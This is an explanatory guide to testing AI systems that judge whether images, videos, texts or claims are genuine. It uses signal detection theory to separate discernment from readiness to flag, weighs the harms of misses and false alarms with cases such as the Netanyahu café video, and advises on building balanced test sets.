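# Measuring AI authenticity judges by discernment rather than rejection rate

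## What an authenticity judge decides, and why catching fakes is half the test

An authenticity judge is an AI system that says whether an item, such as a photograph, video, passage of text or factual claim, is genuine or fake. Some of these systems do only this, while others are general chatbots that people ask. To evaluate a judge, a tester shows it items whose status is already known and compares its verdicts with the right answers. Several published tests count only how many fakes the judge catches, but a system that calls everything fake also catches every fake. A useful evaluation measures discernment, the ability to tell genuine items from fakes, separately from readiness to say "fake".

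### Three kinds of judge

Dedicated detectors examine the item itself for signs that a machine made it. Some look for statistical traces in pixels or word choice, and others look for a deliberate mark. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) describes a detector of the second kind, Google's SynthID. Google invisibly marks the images its AI generates, and a tool in its Gemini app checks for the mark. The tool can confirm that Google's AI made a picture, but it provides little information about pictures from other companies' generators.

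The AI judges most people meet are chatbots. On the social network X, users can tag a chatbot under a post and ask whether it is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 such requests in English to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.

Automated fact-checkers take a claim, search for evidence and return a rating or a written note. Human Progress's *LLMs Show Promising Capabilities for Fact-Checking on Social Media* summarizes a three-month study in which one wrote explanatory notes on X posts containing text, images and video. Fact-checkers often use a scale with several grades between true and false, so anyone testing one as an authenticity judge must first decide which grades count as "fake".

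For all their differences, these systems take in one item, give one verdict and can go wrong in two ways. A verdict of "fake" is a flag. The judge can fail to flag a fake item, or it can flag a genuine one. (It can also decline to answer, which needs scoring rules of its own.)

Both errors occur in practice. In February 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models neutrally worded questions about claims it was checking. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. In many of them a chatbot identified fake material as real, including an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair cabin window. In at least one, a Gemini model made the opposite error, identifying real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated. The model repeated the mistake after Full Fact had published its article.

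The market fire also shows why every test needs a definition of "fake." The footage was real, but it circulated with a false caption. If "fake" means AI-generated, Gemini was wrong to flag the video. If it means misrepresented, Gemini reached the right verdict for the wrong reason.

### The four outcomes

Suppose a tester shows a judge 200 images, half fake and half genuine. Each verdict falls into one of four cells. The numbers are invented.

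| | Judge flags the item | Judge passes the item |
|---|---|---|
| **100 fake items** | 85 hits | 15 misses |
| **100 genuine items** | 10 false alarms | 90 correct passes |

The hit rate is the share of fake items that the judge flags, here 85%. The false-alarm rate is the share of genuine items that it flags, here 10%. The rest of the table follows from these two rates, since the judge misses the other 15% of fakes and correctly passes the other 90% of genuine items. Textbooks call these correct passes "correct rejections", meaning that the observer rightly rejects the idea that a signal is present, but that term is easy to confuse with the rejection rate, which is the share of all items, genuine and fake, that the judge flags. In this example the rejection rate is 95 out of 200, or 47.5%.

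Now compare this discerning judge with two that never look at the images. One flags everything and the other flags nothing.

| | Always flags | Never flags | Discerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits, out of 100 fakes | 100 | 0 | 85 |
| False alarms, out of 100 genuine items | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Score on the fakes alone | 100% | 0% | 85% |
| Score on the mixed test | 50% | 50% | 87.5% |
| Rejection rate on the mixed test | 100% | 0% | 47.5% |

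On the fakes alone, the always-flag judge gets a perfect score and the judge that can tell real from fake comes second. Adding the genuine items reverses the order, because the always-flag judge drops to 50%, the same as random guessing.

The same problem occurs in tests of human memory. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Wixted (2026) describes a person who studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again and says "yes, I saw that one" to each. The person scores 100%, which could reflect an excellent memory or total amnesia. If 25 new faces are mixed in, an amnesiac who always says "yes" scores only 50%. Wixted calls testing only one class of item "a surprisingly common mistake".

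On the mixed test, the always-flag judge and the never-flag judge both score 50%, so their scores don't distinguish them. In *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill?*, Schemer, Tulin and Hameleers (2026) point out that when a survey counts correct answers, someone who believes everything and someone who disbelieves everything can get the same score. The scores also depend on the mix of items. With 180 fakes and 20 genuine items, the always-flag judge would score 90%. Reporting the hit rate and the false-alarm rate side by side avoids both problems.

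The rejection rate is a poor guide to a judge's quality, whatever the mix of genuine and fake items. Half the items on this test are fake, so a perfect judge would flag exactly half, but a judge that guessed by coin flip would also flag about half. If the rate goes up after a software update, the judge may be catching more fakes, flagging more genuine items, or both.

### Tests that contain only fakes

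NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests chatbots on false claims. In its *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts put ten false claims to each chatbot in three styles of prompt. A chatbot succeeds if it refutes the claim in detail or simply classifies it as misinformation, so one that replied "that is misinformation" to every prompt would score 30 out of 30. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) describes the May 2026 round, which covered 11 chatbots and again used ten false claims.

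NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a similar experiment by the American broadcaster and NewsGuard. The researchers wrote 30 questions based on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, and put them to six chatbots. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR's scoring is harder to game, because a full success also required an accurate analysis of the premise or its sources. But because every story was false, a chatbot that habitually denied claims would still have started from the right answer every time.

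NPR's test still shows how often chatbots repeat state propaganda. In *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) accept that a study may legitimately aim only to reduce belief in falsehoods, but they object to drawing a wider conclusion from it. A person who believes little false news may simply believe little news of any kind, and a test with only false items cannot distinguish that person from a discerning one. Likewise, to find out whether chatbots can tell true stories from false ones, NPR would have had to include some true stories that sounded just as unlikely.

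Low scores are hard to interpret too. Chomnalez and Marchl took 20 videos made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, removed the visible watermarks and asked three chatbots two questions about each: "is this real" and "is this AI-generated". They counted an answer as a success only if the chatbot said the video was AI-generated. Grok did so in 2 of 40 answers, ChatGPT in 3 and Gemini in 9. Even without a test on genuine videos, hit rates this low rule the chatbots out as detectors of such videos, but they don't explain the failures. The chatbots may have detected no signs of forgery, or they may have detected some and still been very reluctant to say "AI-generated". Including genuine videos would have helped to separate these explanations.

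Judging genuine items correctly also matters because false alarms do harm. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) reports an experiment in which people believed true headlines less when an AI fact-checker had wrongly labeled them false.

### Ability and readiness to flag

Signal detection theory is the standard way to separate a judge's ability to tell fakes from genuine items from its tendency to flag. The always-flag judge lacks that ability and flags too readily. The theory assumes that each item raises some level of suspicion in the judge. Fakes raise more on average, but the two groups overlap, so a clumsy real photograph can look odder than a good forgery. The judge flags any item that raises suspicion above a certain threshold.

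Two quantities then describe the judge. Its ability is the distance between the two groups on the scale of suspicion, and its readiness to flag depends on where the cut-off sits. Lowering the cut-off catches more fakes but also flags more genuine items, without changing the distance between the groups. As long as the groups overlap, no cut-off eliminates both kinds of error. Sensitivity, written d′, estimates ability, and the criterion, written c, estimates readiness to flag. Both come from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate by simple formulas.

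Plain accuracy combines the two quantities, even on a mixed test. Wixted compares two people who take the face test. One gets 84% of both the old and the new faces right. The other says "old" more readily, and so gets 98% of the old faces right but only 50% of the new ones, for an average of 74%. Under the theory's usual assumptions, their memories are equally good, and the ten-point gap comes entirely from how readily they say "old".

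Wixted traces the basic idea of signal detection theory to Gustav Fechner, who in 1860 treated the felt heaviness of a weight as a noisy measurement. The radar work began with a 1947 memorandum on target detection by the mathematician Jess Marcum, which the John Templeton Foundation's *Gullibility's Mirror Image* credits with laying the groundwork for the field. According to Acoustics Today (2021), Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall developed the mathematics of ideal detection at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group in the 1950s. Their colleague Spike Tanner applied it to the human senses, and John Swets and David Green built it into a general theory of perception. The theory is often said to come from the study of radar operators, who had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft or noise, but on this account those decisions were one of its applications rather than its source.

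Psychologists later applied the theory to news. In *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, Batailler, Brannon and colleagues (2022) used it to reanalyze existing data. They measured people's ability to tell real news from fake separately from their tendency to answer "real" or "fake" whatever they saw.

Gawronski, Ng and Luke (2023), in *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, studied how people judge the truth of political statements and decide which ones to share, using four experiments with 2,423 people. People were fairly good at judging what was true, but truth had little effect on what they chose to share. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng point out in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions* that people were also much more reluctant to share a statement than to call it true. Their sharing decisions were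 therefore more cautious but less discerning than their judgments of truth.

Blanket scepticism is a tendency to flag items as fake whether they are genuine or not. *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education* found something like it among students who scored high on a measure of open-minded thinking, who rated both false and true news as less reliable than other students did. A milder bias towards scepticism seems to be common. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled experiments with 194,438 participants and found that people could tell true news from false, but were somewhat better at recognizing false news as false than true news as true. Testing those people only on false news would have made their judgement look better than it was.

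### Which way round the labels go

In signal detection theory, one class of item must be the signal. The choice is arbitrary, and from here on fakes are the signal. A hit is a flagged fake, a false alarm is a flagged genuine item, and a negative criterion means that the judge leans towards answering "fake".

Much of the research on misinformation does the reverse. For Gawronski, Ng and Luke, the signal is true information, so calling a true statement true is the hit and believing a false one is the false alarm. Every cell changes its name:

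| What happens | Fake as the signal | True information as the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags a fake item | Hit | Correct rejection |
| Judge passes a fake item | Miss | False alarm |
| Judge flags a genuine item | False alarm | Miss |
| Judge passes a genuine item | Correct pass | Hit |

A "high false-alarm rate" in that literature therefore means that people are gullible, whereas for an authenticity judge it means that the system is too suspicious. Both conventions give the same estimate of ability, but the criterion changes sign. "Threshold" is also ambiguous, because someone with a high threshold for accepting news is sceptical, while a detector with a high threshold for flagging is lenient.

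"Sensitivity" is the most confusing term, because in machine learning and medicine it means the hit rate, which machine learning also calls recall. The always-flag judge has 100% sensitivity in that sense but none in the signal-detection sense, since it treats genuine and fake items alike. A claim that a detector has "high sensitivity" is therefore ambiguous, and if it refers to the hit rate, readers also need the false-alarm rate to evaluate the detector.

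## Working out what each kind of error costs

The hit rate and the false-alarm rate show how often a judge makes each kind of error, but not how much the errors matter, which depends on what people do with the verdicts. If a newsroom uses a judge to pick out photographs for an editor to check, a false alarm wastes a few minutes of the editor's time. A student can lose a degree over a false alarm if the university treats a flag as proof of cheating. A false-alarm rate of 10% might be acceptable in the newsroom but would be indefensible at the university.

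Testers should estimate how much harm each kind of error does before they compute any scores. If they wait until they have seen the results, they may be tempted to decide that their favored judge's errors are the less harmful ones.

### Who loses from each error

A tester can start by writing down who sees each verdict, what they do next, and whether anyone checks the verdict before acting on it. Then the tester lists everyone who loses something if the verdict is wrong, including people who never use the judge, such as the person in a photograph or the author of an essay. Some losses are easier to reverse than others. An editor can publish a genuine photograph a day late, but a company may never recover money it sent to a fraudster.

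| Use | Who loses from a miss | Who loses from a false alarm | What follows a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsroom screening videos that readers send in | Readers who believe the fake, and anyone it defames | The sender, and readers who get the news late | An editor investigates |
| Company screening phone calls that request payments | The company | The genuine caller, who has to wait | An employee calls back on a known number |
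| University screening essays | Students who did their own work | The accused student | Possibly a misconduct hearing |
| Chatbot answering questions on a social network | Readers who believe the fake, and the people it depicts | Readers who reject real evidence, and anyone relying on that evidence | Usually nothing, except that users repeat the verdict |

People who choose a judge often bear only some of the consequences of its errors. A platform that gets blamed for missing fakes, but rarely for casting doubt on real footage, has a reason to prefer a judge that flags too much. Listing the consequences of both kinds of error makes this incentive harder to overlook.

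### How a real video became "proof" of a death

During the Iran war in March 2026, social media users spread a false rumor that Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had died. The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms in nine days (Tuquero, 2026, *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*). Some users thought they saw six fingers on Netanyahu's hand in footage of a March 12 press conference and concluded that the footage was AI-generated. The extra finger was the bulge of his palm (Chowdhury, 2026, *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*), but Grok also told users that the footage was AI-generated. On March 15, Netanyahu answered the rumor with a video from a café near Jerusalem, in which he ordered coffee and held up both hands.

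The café video was genuine but had a slightly blurred background. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, suspect that someone had applied a filter or a light edit. Experts who examined the video for Chowdhury's outlet, the Indian fact-checker BOOM, thought the phone had probably recorded in portrait mode, which blurs backgrounds automatically.

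Users then ran the clip through Hive, a commercial AI detector, which rated it "likely to be AI-Generated" with a probability of 96.9%. Blachez and colleagues think the blur misled the detector. Hive did not answer their questions, so the cause remains a guess. (In their own audit of five detectors, Hive correctly passed all 15 genuine photographs.)

The score changed meaning as people passed it on. IBTimes UK's *'They Say I'm What?'* quotes an X post claiming that an app had shown the video to be "96.9% created with AI" and "not real". Hive had estimated the chance that the video was AI-generated, but the post presented this as the share of the video that AI had created. Neither of the post's claims follows from the score, and even if software had altered the picture, Netanyahu could still have been in the café.

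Anti-Israel and pro-Iran users then cited the Hive result as proof that an attack had killed Netanyahu. Even a fabricated video would not have proved this, since people can also fabricate videos of living politicians. IBTimes UK's *'Proof-Of-Life' Or Deepfake?* reproduces a reply in which Grok also called the clip a deepfake and denied that any such event had taken place. Anyone who consulted both Hive and Grok would have found that they agreed, even though both were wrong.

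Much of the evidence that the video was real came from outside it. The café posted its own pictures of the visit, and Tuquero matched the beams and shelves in the video to footage of the same interior from 2025. Three expert teams working with the human rights organization WITNESS found no significant evidence of AI manipulation, and neither did the detection company GetReal Security. Two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results but established that a screen in the café showed a date in 2026, where doubters had read 2024.

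The detector's share of the harm is hard to determine. The rumor had been spreading for days before the café video appeared, and nobody has measured how many people believed it because of the 96.9% score. But the false alarm did give doubters a number to quote when the public had good reason to want to know whether a wartime leader was alive. Netanyahu posted another video the next day, and X users labeled that one fake too through Community Notes, the site's system for correcting posts.

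A miss could have been just as serious. If Netanyahu had died and his government had released a convincing fake, a judge that accepted it as real would have helped conceal his death during a war. For this kind of use, a tester would have to list large harms for both kinds of error.

### The liar's dividend

Netanyahu wanted people to believe the café video, but someone caught on a damaging recording may benefit from falsely calling it fake. The law scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend in 2019. It arises because people know that realistic fakes exist, so they may believe someone who calls a genuine recording fake. If a judge also flags the recording as fake, that person can cite its verdict.

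Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested the idea in *The Liar's Dividend* through five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant read about or watched a real incident in which one of four politicians (two Democrats and two Republicans) said something insensitive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants saw no response from the politician. Others read an invented statement that dismissed the story as misinformation, either by stressing how hard it is to know what is true or by blaming political opponents. Participants then rated their support for the politician.

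When participants had read about the scandal, the politician's false claim of misinformation raised support by 0.17 standard deviations across the four experiments if it stressed uncertainty and by 0.21 if it blamed opponents. Political psychologists usually call an effect of 0.1 small and one of 0.2 medium. In the first experiment, about 44% of participants opposed a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% when the politician claimed misinformation. Even people from the opposing party became somewhat less hostile.

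The lie mostly failed against video. Only one of four tests showed a gain, which was 0.14 standard deviations for the statement that blamed opponents. Schiff and colleagues ran that test just after the 2022 midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been unusually strong. They also expected the lie to reduce trust in the media, but found no such effect when they compared it with silence.

The remaining experiment compared falsely claiming misinformation with other responses to a scandal reported in text. The false claim earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than an apology, but not significantly more than a plain denial. Some of the dividend may therefore come simply from denying the story.

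Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) found a dividend for video as well in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*. They showed 182 people in Germany genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words in a speech, along with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either a false statement that the video was a deepfake or an apology. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they lied, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologized. People who read the lie were also more inclined to think the video was manipulated. Trust in the media again stayed about the same.

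However, a politician who apologizes admits the offense, and the experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent. The researchers estimated that changed beliefs about the video accounted for only 0.20 points of a total difference of 1.22. Much of the rest could be damage from the apology itself. Most participants were students, and none could vote for the politicians they were judging, so the result may not carry over to an election.

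Outside the laboratory, the lie can fail badly. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, describes how the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol dismissed an authentic leaked recording of himself as AI-generated in July 2023. Of 105 of the most-liked replies to his statement on X, 91.4% expressed distrust and 1.9% expressed trust, though popular replies are not a representative sample of public opinion. Many of those who doubted him thought AI could not yet produce a recording with such inside jokes and overlapping voices, an argument that gets weaker as the technology improves.

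None of these studies gave the politician a detector's verdict to cite, so they don't measure how much a false alarm would strengthen a denial. The early experiments suggest that written reports are more vulnerable than video, but most of that evidence predates the current video generators. According to Chowdhury, some human rights groups now verify genuine conflict footage in advance because they expect someone to call it AI-generated. This extra work is another harm of misplaced doubt, and it falls on people who have faked nothing.

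### How readers respond to wrong verdicts

Experiments with AI fact-checkers measure the effect of false alarms more directly. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna and colleagues showed 40 political headlines, half true and half false, to 2,159 Americans. Some participants also saw verdicts from ChatGPT 3.5, a 2023 model far weaker than current ones. It labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two, so it would have scored 90% on a test containing only fakes. Of the 20 true headlines, it labeled three true and four false, and was unsure about 13.

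These verdicts did not make readers more discerning. Discernment was measured as the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false headlines they believed. It was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who had to view ChatGPT's verdicts than among people who saw none, though the difference could be due to chance. Belief in true headlines that ChatGPT labeled false fell by 12.75 points. Belief in false headlines that it labeled unsure rose by 9.12 points, perhaps because readers took that label as a mild endorsement.

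Fact-checks written by people raised discernment by about 18 points, mainly by increasing belief in the true headlines. Readers already rejected many of the false headlines but needed confirmation of the true ones, which ChatGPT gave only three times.

The closest later test used a much better judge. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, ran two studies in which 705 Americans questioned a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 with access to web search. The researchers made some versions lean left and others right. Depending on the version and the study, the chatbot correctly labeled 80% to 91% of true headlines and 85% to 91% of false ones. Participants rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation. The average changes were:

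| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in study 1 | Change in study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | "True" (correct pass) | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | "False" (false alarm) | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | "False" (hit) | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | "True" (miss) | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Correct verdicts now helped with both kinds of headline. But people also followed the chatbot when it was wrong, and a false alarm moved their trust two to four times as far as a miss. The comparison is rough because the chatbot made few errors and the headlines it got wrong were not a random sample. Still, it is a reason to doubt the common assumption that wrongly rejecting a true story is harmless.

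People benefit from following a judge that is right. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants checked facts with an AI that always gave the correct answer, and their accuracy rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. But readers who can't tell a correct verdict from a wrong one will follow both. A more accurate judge makes fewer mistakes, but each one may still do as much damage.

### Adding doubt to readers who already doubt

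The effect of a suspicious judge also depends on how suspicious its users already are. In Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis of news judgments, which draws on 67 articles and 40 countries, people showed large discernment, rating true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Their lean towards doubt was much smaller, with ratings of true news 0.32 standard deviations further from the ideal than ratings of false news.

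On a scale from 0 (inaccurate) to 1 (accurate), people's raw average ratings were 0.36 for false news and 0.60 for true news. Perfect ratings would be 0 and 1, so the average error was 0.36 for false news and 0.40 for true news. If a judge made everyone more suspicious and lowered every rating by 0.10, false news would get 0.26 and true news 0.50. The gap would still be 0.24 and the two errors would still add up to 0.76, but more of the error would fall on true news.

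That trade could be worth making if believing a false story did much more harm than rejecting a true one. Without an argument for that, Pfänder and Altay's results suggest the trade is a bad one, since people have more to gain from accepting true news than from rejecting even more false news. People were also clearly biased towards scepticism when a story went against their politics, but showed no significant bias when it agreed with them. A judge that casts doubt on everything would give them further grounds to reject true stories they already dislike.

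These averages come from experiments with news items, in which the false items were stories that fact-checkers had singled out. People may be less discerning, or less suspicious, when they look at photographs or hear a familiar voice on the phone. A tester who knows who uses the judge should find out how those people behave.

On X, much of the content that people doubt seems to be true. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, sampled requests for Grok to verify posts in January and February 2026. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of them to be true. This is only an estimate, because Grok makes mistakes, but in a smaller sample another AI system, Perplexity, agreed with roughly four out of five of its verdicts. A false alarm about an accurate post confirms a mistaken doubt that a correct answer could have relieved. Community Notes can't relieve such doubts, because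 X's rules don't allow notes that vouch for a post to appear beneath it.

### Accusations of AI writing

Flagging a text as AI-generated usually implies that the named author did not write it, so a false alarm wrongly accuses a person or an organization.

Some companies sell something close to an always-flag judge. *Dubious AI detectors drive 'pay-to-humanise' scam*, an investigation by the news agency AFP published in The Star, describes three online text detectors that flagged every human-written sample AFP tried. The samples were in four languages and included passages from a Hungarian classic published in 1916. The detectors also flagged nonsense. Two appeared to work without an internet connection, which suggests their results may be scripted. One, JustDone, rated a human-written report on the Iran war as 88% AI and then offered to "humanize" it for up to $9.99. The company told AFP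 that no detector is perfectly accurate and that its free version may be less precise.

In early 2026, pro-government influencers in Hungary used screenshots from JustDone to claim that AI had written an entire document outlining the opposition's election campaign. AFP called the claim unfounded, but people who saw only the screenshots had no way of knowing that JustDone would also have flagged a novel from 1916 as AI-written.

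A political party can answer such a charge in public. A student facing a misconduct hearing has less power, and it is difficult to prove authorship without saved drafts. Cornell University told AFP that detection technologies are unlikely to provide a workable solution. When weighing the harm from each kind of error in this setting, the tester should ask what evidence an innocent writer could offer. If there is very little, false alarms are serious even when they are rare.

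### What a miss costs

Fakes harm people too, sometimes before anyone can respond. In January 2026 the White House shared a photograph of a protester arrested in Minneapolis, altered to add tears and darken her skin. According to Poynter (2026), several news outlets exposed the alteration, some using AI detection tools, but millions had already seen the image on X. A reliable flag in the first few minutes could have warned many of them.

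Official channels can also spread other people's fakes. Mohamed describes a recording from March 2024 in which Sudan's paramilitary commander, known as Hemedti, seemed to conspire with civilian political leaders. Members of the public had made it with AI. Although it was declared to be AI-made, people later shared it as authentic and national television broadcast it. In a country at war, a broadcaster that mistakes a fake for evidence can turn its audience against people who never took part in the conversation.

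In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) tested fake material about an innocent politician on 2,085 participants. Videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially damaged the politician's reputation, while text alone did not. It made no difference whether the makers had used AI or conventional editing. A judge that looks only for signs of AI could therefore miss conventionally edited fakes that are just as harmful, and a tester should count those misses if the purpose is to protect reputations.

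Some fakes do much more damage than others. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* reports an experiment in which one deepfake of the Irish politician Simon Harris reduced participants' desire to vote for him by 23%, while deepfakes of another Irish politician, Mary Lou McDonald, had no effect on voting intentions.

Catching a fake does not always prevent the harm, either. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Some American participants watched an altered video in which Representative Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathize with the rioters who had breached the Capitol. Deepfakes like this one hurt politicians even when viewers realized the videos were fake. Dan found that journalists' fact-checks reduced the damage, so a flag can prevent some of it. But a tester who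 counts the fake's entire effect against a miss, rather than only the harm a flag would have prevented, will make suspicion look better than it is.

### Where a suspicious judge is justified

A judge that leans toward flagging makes most sense when a miss would do serious harm and a flag leads only to a quick, private check. For example, if an employee can verify a payment request by calling back on a known number, a false alarm delays a genuine payment by a few minutes, while a miss could lose all of the money. Similar reasoning applies to a newsroom deciding whether to air a leaked recording, as long as an editor has time to investigate.

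A flag prevents a miss only if someone checks the flagged item. If a judge flags hundreds of genuine items a day, reviewers will fall behind or start approving items without looking, and the flags will stop preventing misses. The time spent checking genuine items should count as a harm of false alarms, even when nobody is wrongly accused.

The case for suspicion is much weaker when a flag alone can do harm. A public label on a real video can discredit it immediately, and a misconduct charge can hurt a student even if the university later drops it. For these uses, a judge should need stronger evidence before flagging, and a person should review that evidence before anyone announces a verdict. Choosing a threshold can start with a rough estimate of how many false alarms would be as bad as one miss.

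People can also use the same judge in very different ways. An editor who privately received Hive's 96.9% score could have called the café to ask whether Netanyahu had been there, but people on X treated the score as conclusive.

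## Building a test set of genuine and fake items

Once the tester knows who loses from each kind of error, they collect the items that the judge will see, and this choice can decide the result. Mistakes in the answer key make a good judge look bad, while a poor judge looks good if all the fakes happen to be square pictures and none of the genuine items are. The tester has to decide what counts as fake, which items to include, how to group them and how many to use, and exclude items that the model already knows.

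### Decide what "fake" means

The tester has to pick one question and label every item by it, because "Did AI make this?", "Did AI edit this?", "Is this misleading?" and "Is this false?" can have different answers for the same picture.

Fact-checkers often meet awkward cases. Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online* examines a photograph that John Swinney of the Scottish National Party shared from a press call. The billboard in it was brighter than in agency photographs of a very similar scene, and some of the lettering was garbled. The party said it had edited the picture quickly because sunlight obscured the billboard, and that the people were "100% real", but it didn't say whether it had used AI. Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* examines a picture that carries Google's invisible SynthID watermark and had been online for months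 before the march it supposedly showed.

| Item | Made with AI? | Edited with AI? | Misleading? | False claim attached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real footage of a 2020 market fire, shared with a false caption | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Crowd picture passed off as the march | One or the other | One or the other | Yes | Yes |
| Press-call photograph with a retouched billboard | No | Unknown | Arguable | No |
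| Real photograph cropped to make a small crowd look large, with a true caption | No | No | Yes | No |
| AI illustration that its publisher labels as AI | Yes | No | No | No |

The crowd picture is easy to label, but it is a weak test of the judge because the judge could flag it for either reason. The market fire is more useful because the right verdict depends on the definition. The main score should exclude any item the tester can't label under the chosen definition, such as the press-call photograph when the question is whether AI was used to edit it.

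The definitions also cover very different amounts of material. According to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. A perfect detector of AI-generated content would pass any false items in the other three-quarters.

A judge can correctly detect that AI was used on an image but mistake a fully generated image for an edited photograph. Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, describes an image that the news site Gizmodo created with Gemini. It showed Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with Grimace, a McDonald's mascot. Gemini correctly replied that the image was "artificially generated or edited". It then said that Grimace had been inserted into an original photograph from March 2024, but Gizmodo could find no such photograph. Gemini's answer is a hit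 if the test is about whether AI played any part, but a miss if it is about whether the meeting on the golf course happened.

The tester's question to the judge has to match the label. "Is this real?" could mean any of the four questions, and a chatbot may answer a different one each time. "Did AI generate or alter any part of this image?" is less ambiguous.

### Check how firm each label is

Full Fact (2026) reported in October that Google's SynthID Detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied this. According to Full Fact, Google then updated the tool, which now labels the images "Unsure".

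These may well be five false alarms, but a denial from the person who posted a picture is fairly weak evidence for an answer key. A politician may have a reason to deny using AI, or may not know what an aide or the phone's software did to the picture. The words "or edited" make the problem worse, because a photograph of a real event could still have gone through an AI sharpening tool. Full Fact calls the images "apparently real", which is about as much as the denials can support.

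Google's update doesn't settle the labels either. The tool's verdict on the five pictures has changed from flagged to "unsure", which doesn't confirm that they are genuine, so the new verdicts count as abstentions rather than correct passes. Someone would also have to test whether the updated tool is now unsure about images that do come from Google's AI. And the five pictures can't show how often the tool flags genuine ones, because they became news for having been flagged.

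Better evidence usually comes from outside the item. For a photograph, the tester can ask for the original camera file or look for other people's pictures of the same scene, as Full Fact did with the press call. For an essay, the tester can use work that students wrote under supervision, or that somebody published before AI could write essays. Fakes are simpler, since the tester can make them and record how.

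If an existing detector labels the items, the test measures agreement with that detector, including its mistakes. A detector can also give different results for the same item. The Intercept (2026) repeatedly tested Gemini on the White House's altered photograph of a crying protester. Gemini first reported that the image contained markers of manipulation with Google's AI tools, but in the third test it reported that Google's AI had not made the image. *Warning* (Schenk, 2026) found that Gemini seemed to mix up watermark results for different files in the same chat, producing errors in both directions. The remedy is to open a new chat for every item, a good rule for testing any chatbot because an earlier item can influence a later verdict.

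A watermark can at best support the label "fake", because its absence doesn't show that a picture is genuine. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, announced a public website that identifies content made with Google's AI or the tools of its partners, which Novak lists as OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. When Gizmodo uploaded a picture made with Grok, the site found no watermark and warned that a non-partner's tool might have generated it. Even when a watermark is present, it doesn't show whether AI created the image or modified an existing one, since Google told the charity Full Fact for *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI* that the mark is the same in both cases.

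### Include genuine items that could fool the judge

Many test sets take their genuine items from convenient sources, such as libraries of sharp, well-lit stock photographs. A judge can accept all of these as genuine and still misjudge the pictures that people actually ask about. Rawad Baroud, who runs the detection company ZeroGPT, told NewsGuard that resizing, compression, blur, high contrast and unusual lighting can all make a detector flag real images, and that news images from conflict zones often have several of these qualities. These news images are also among the pictures for which a false alarm does the most harm.

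A tester should look for genuine items that have been through ordinary use, such as a photograph saved from a messaging app, a screenshot of a video, or a phone picture with a filter. NewsGuard's audit included lightly edited photographs. The test set should also include true claims that sound made up. If the true claims are all dull and the false ones are all sensational, a judge can score well by rejecting anything surprising.

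It helps to keep several versions of the same item. For example, a tester with 100 genuine videos could make a copy of each with a blurred background. If the judge passes the originals and flags many of the copies, the blur is responsible, since nothing else has changed. A test like this on Hive could have shown whether blur alone tends to trigger it, as Blachez and colleagues suspected after it flagged Netanyahu's café video. The tester has to decide in advance whether a blurred copy still counts as genuine under the chosen definition.

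Not every genuine item should be difficult. A set of only war photographs would give a false-alarm rate far higher than most users would experience. It is safer to draw one group at random from the material the judge will be used on, add a second group of hard cases, and always report their results separately.

### Match the fakes to the genuine items

A shortcut is a feature that separates genuine from fake items in the test set but not in the world. Suppose all the genuine photographs come from a news agency as large JPEG files and all the fakes come straight from a generator as small PNG files. A judge could get every answer right from the file format alone, then fail on pictures from a social network that converts everything to JPEG. The tester can prevent this by putting every picture through the same resizing and compression.

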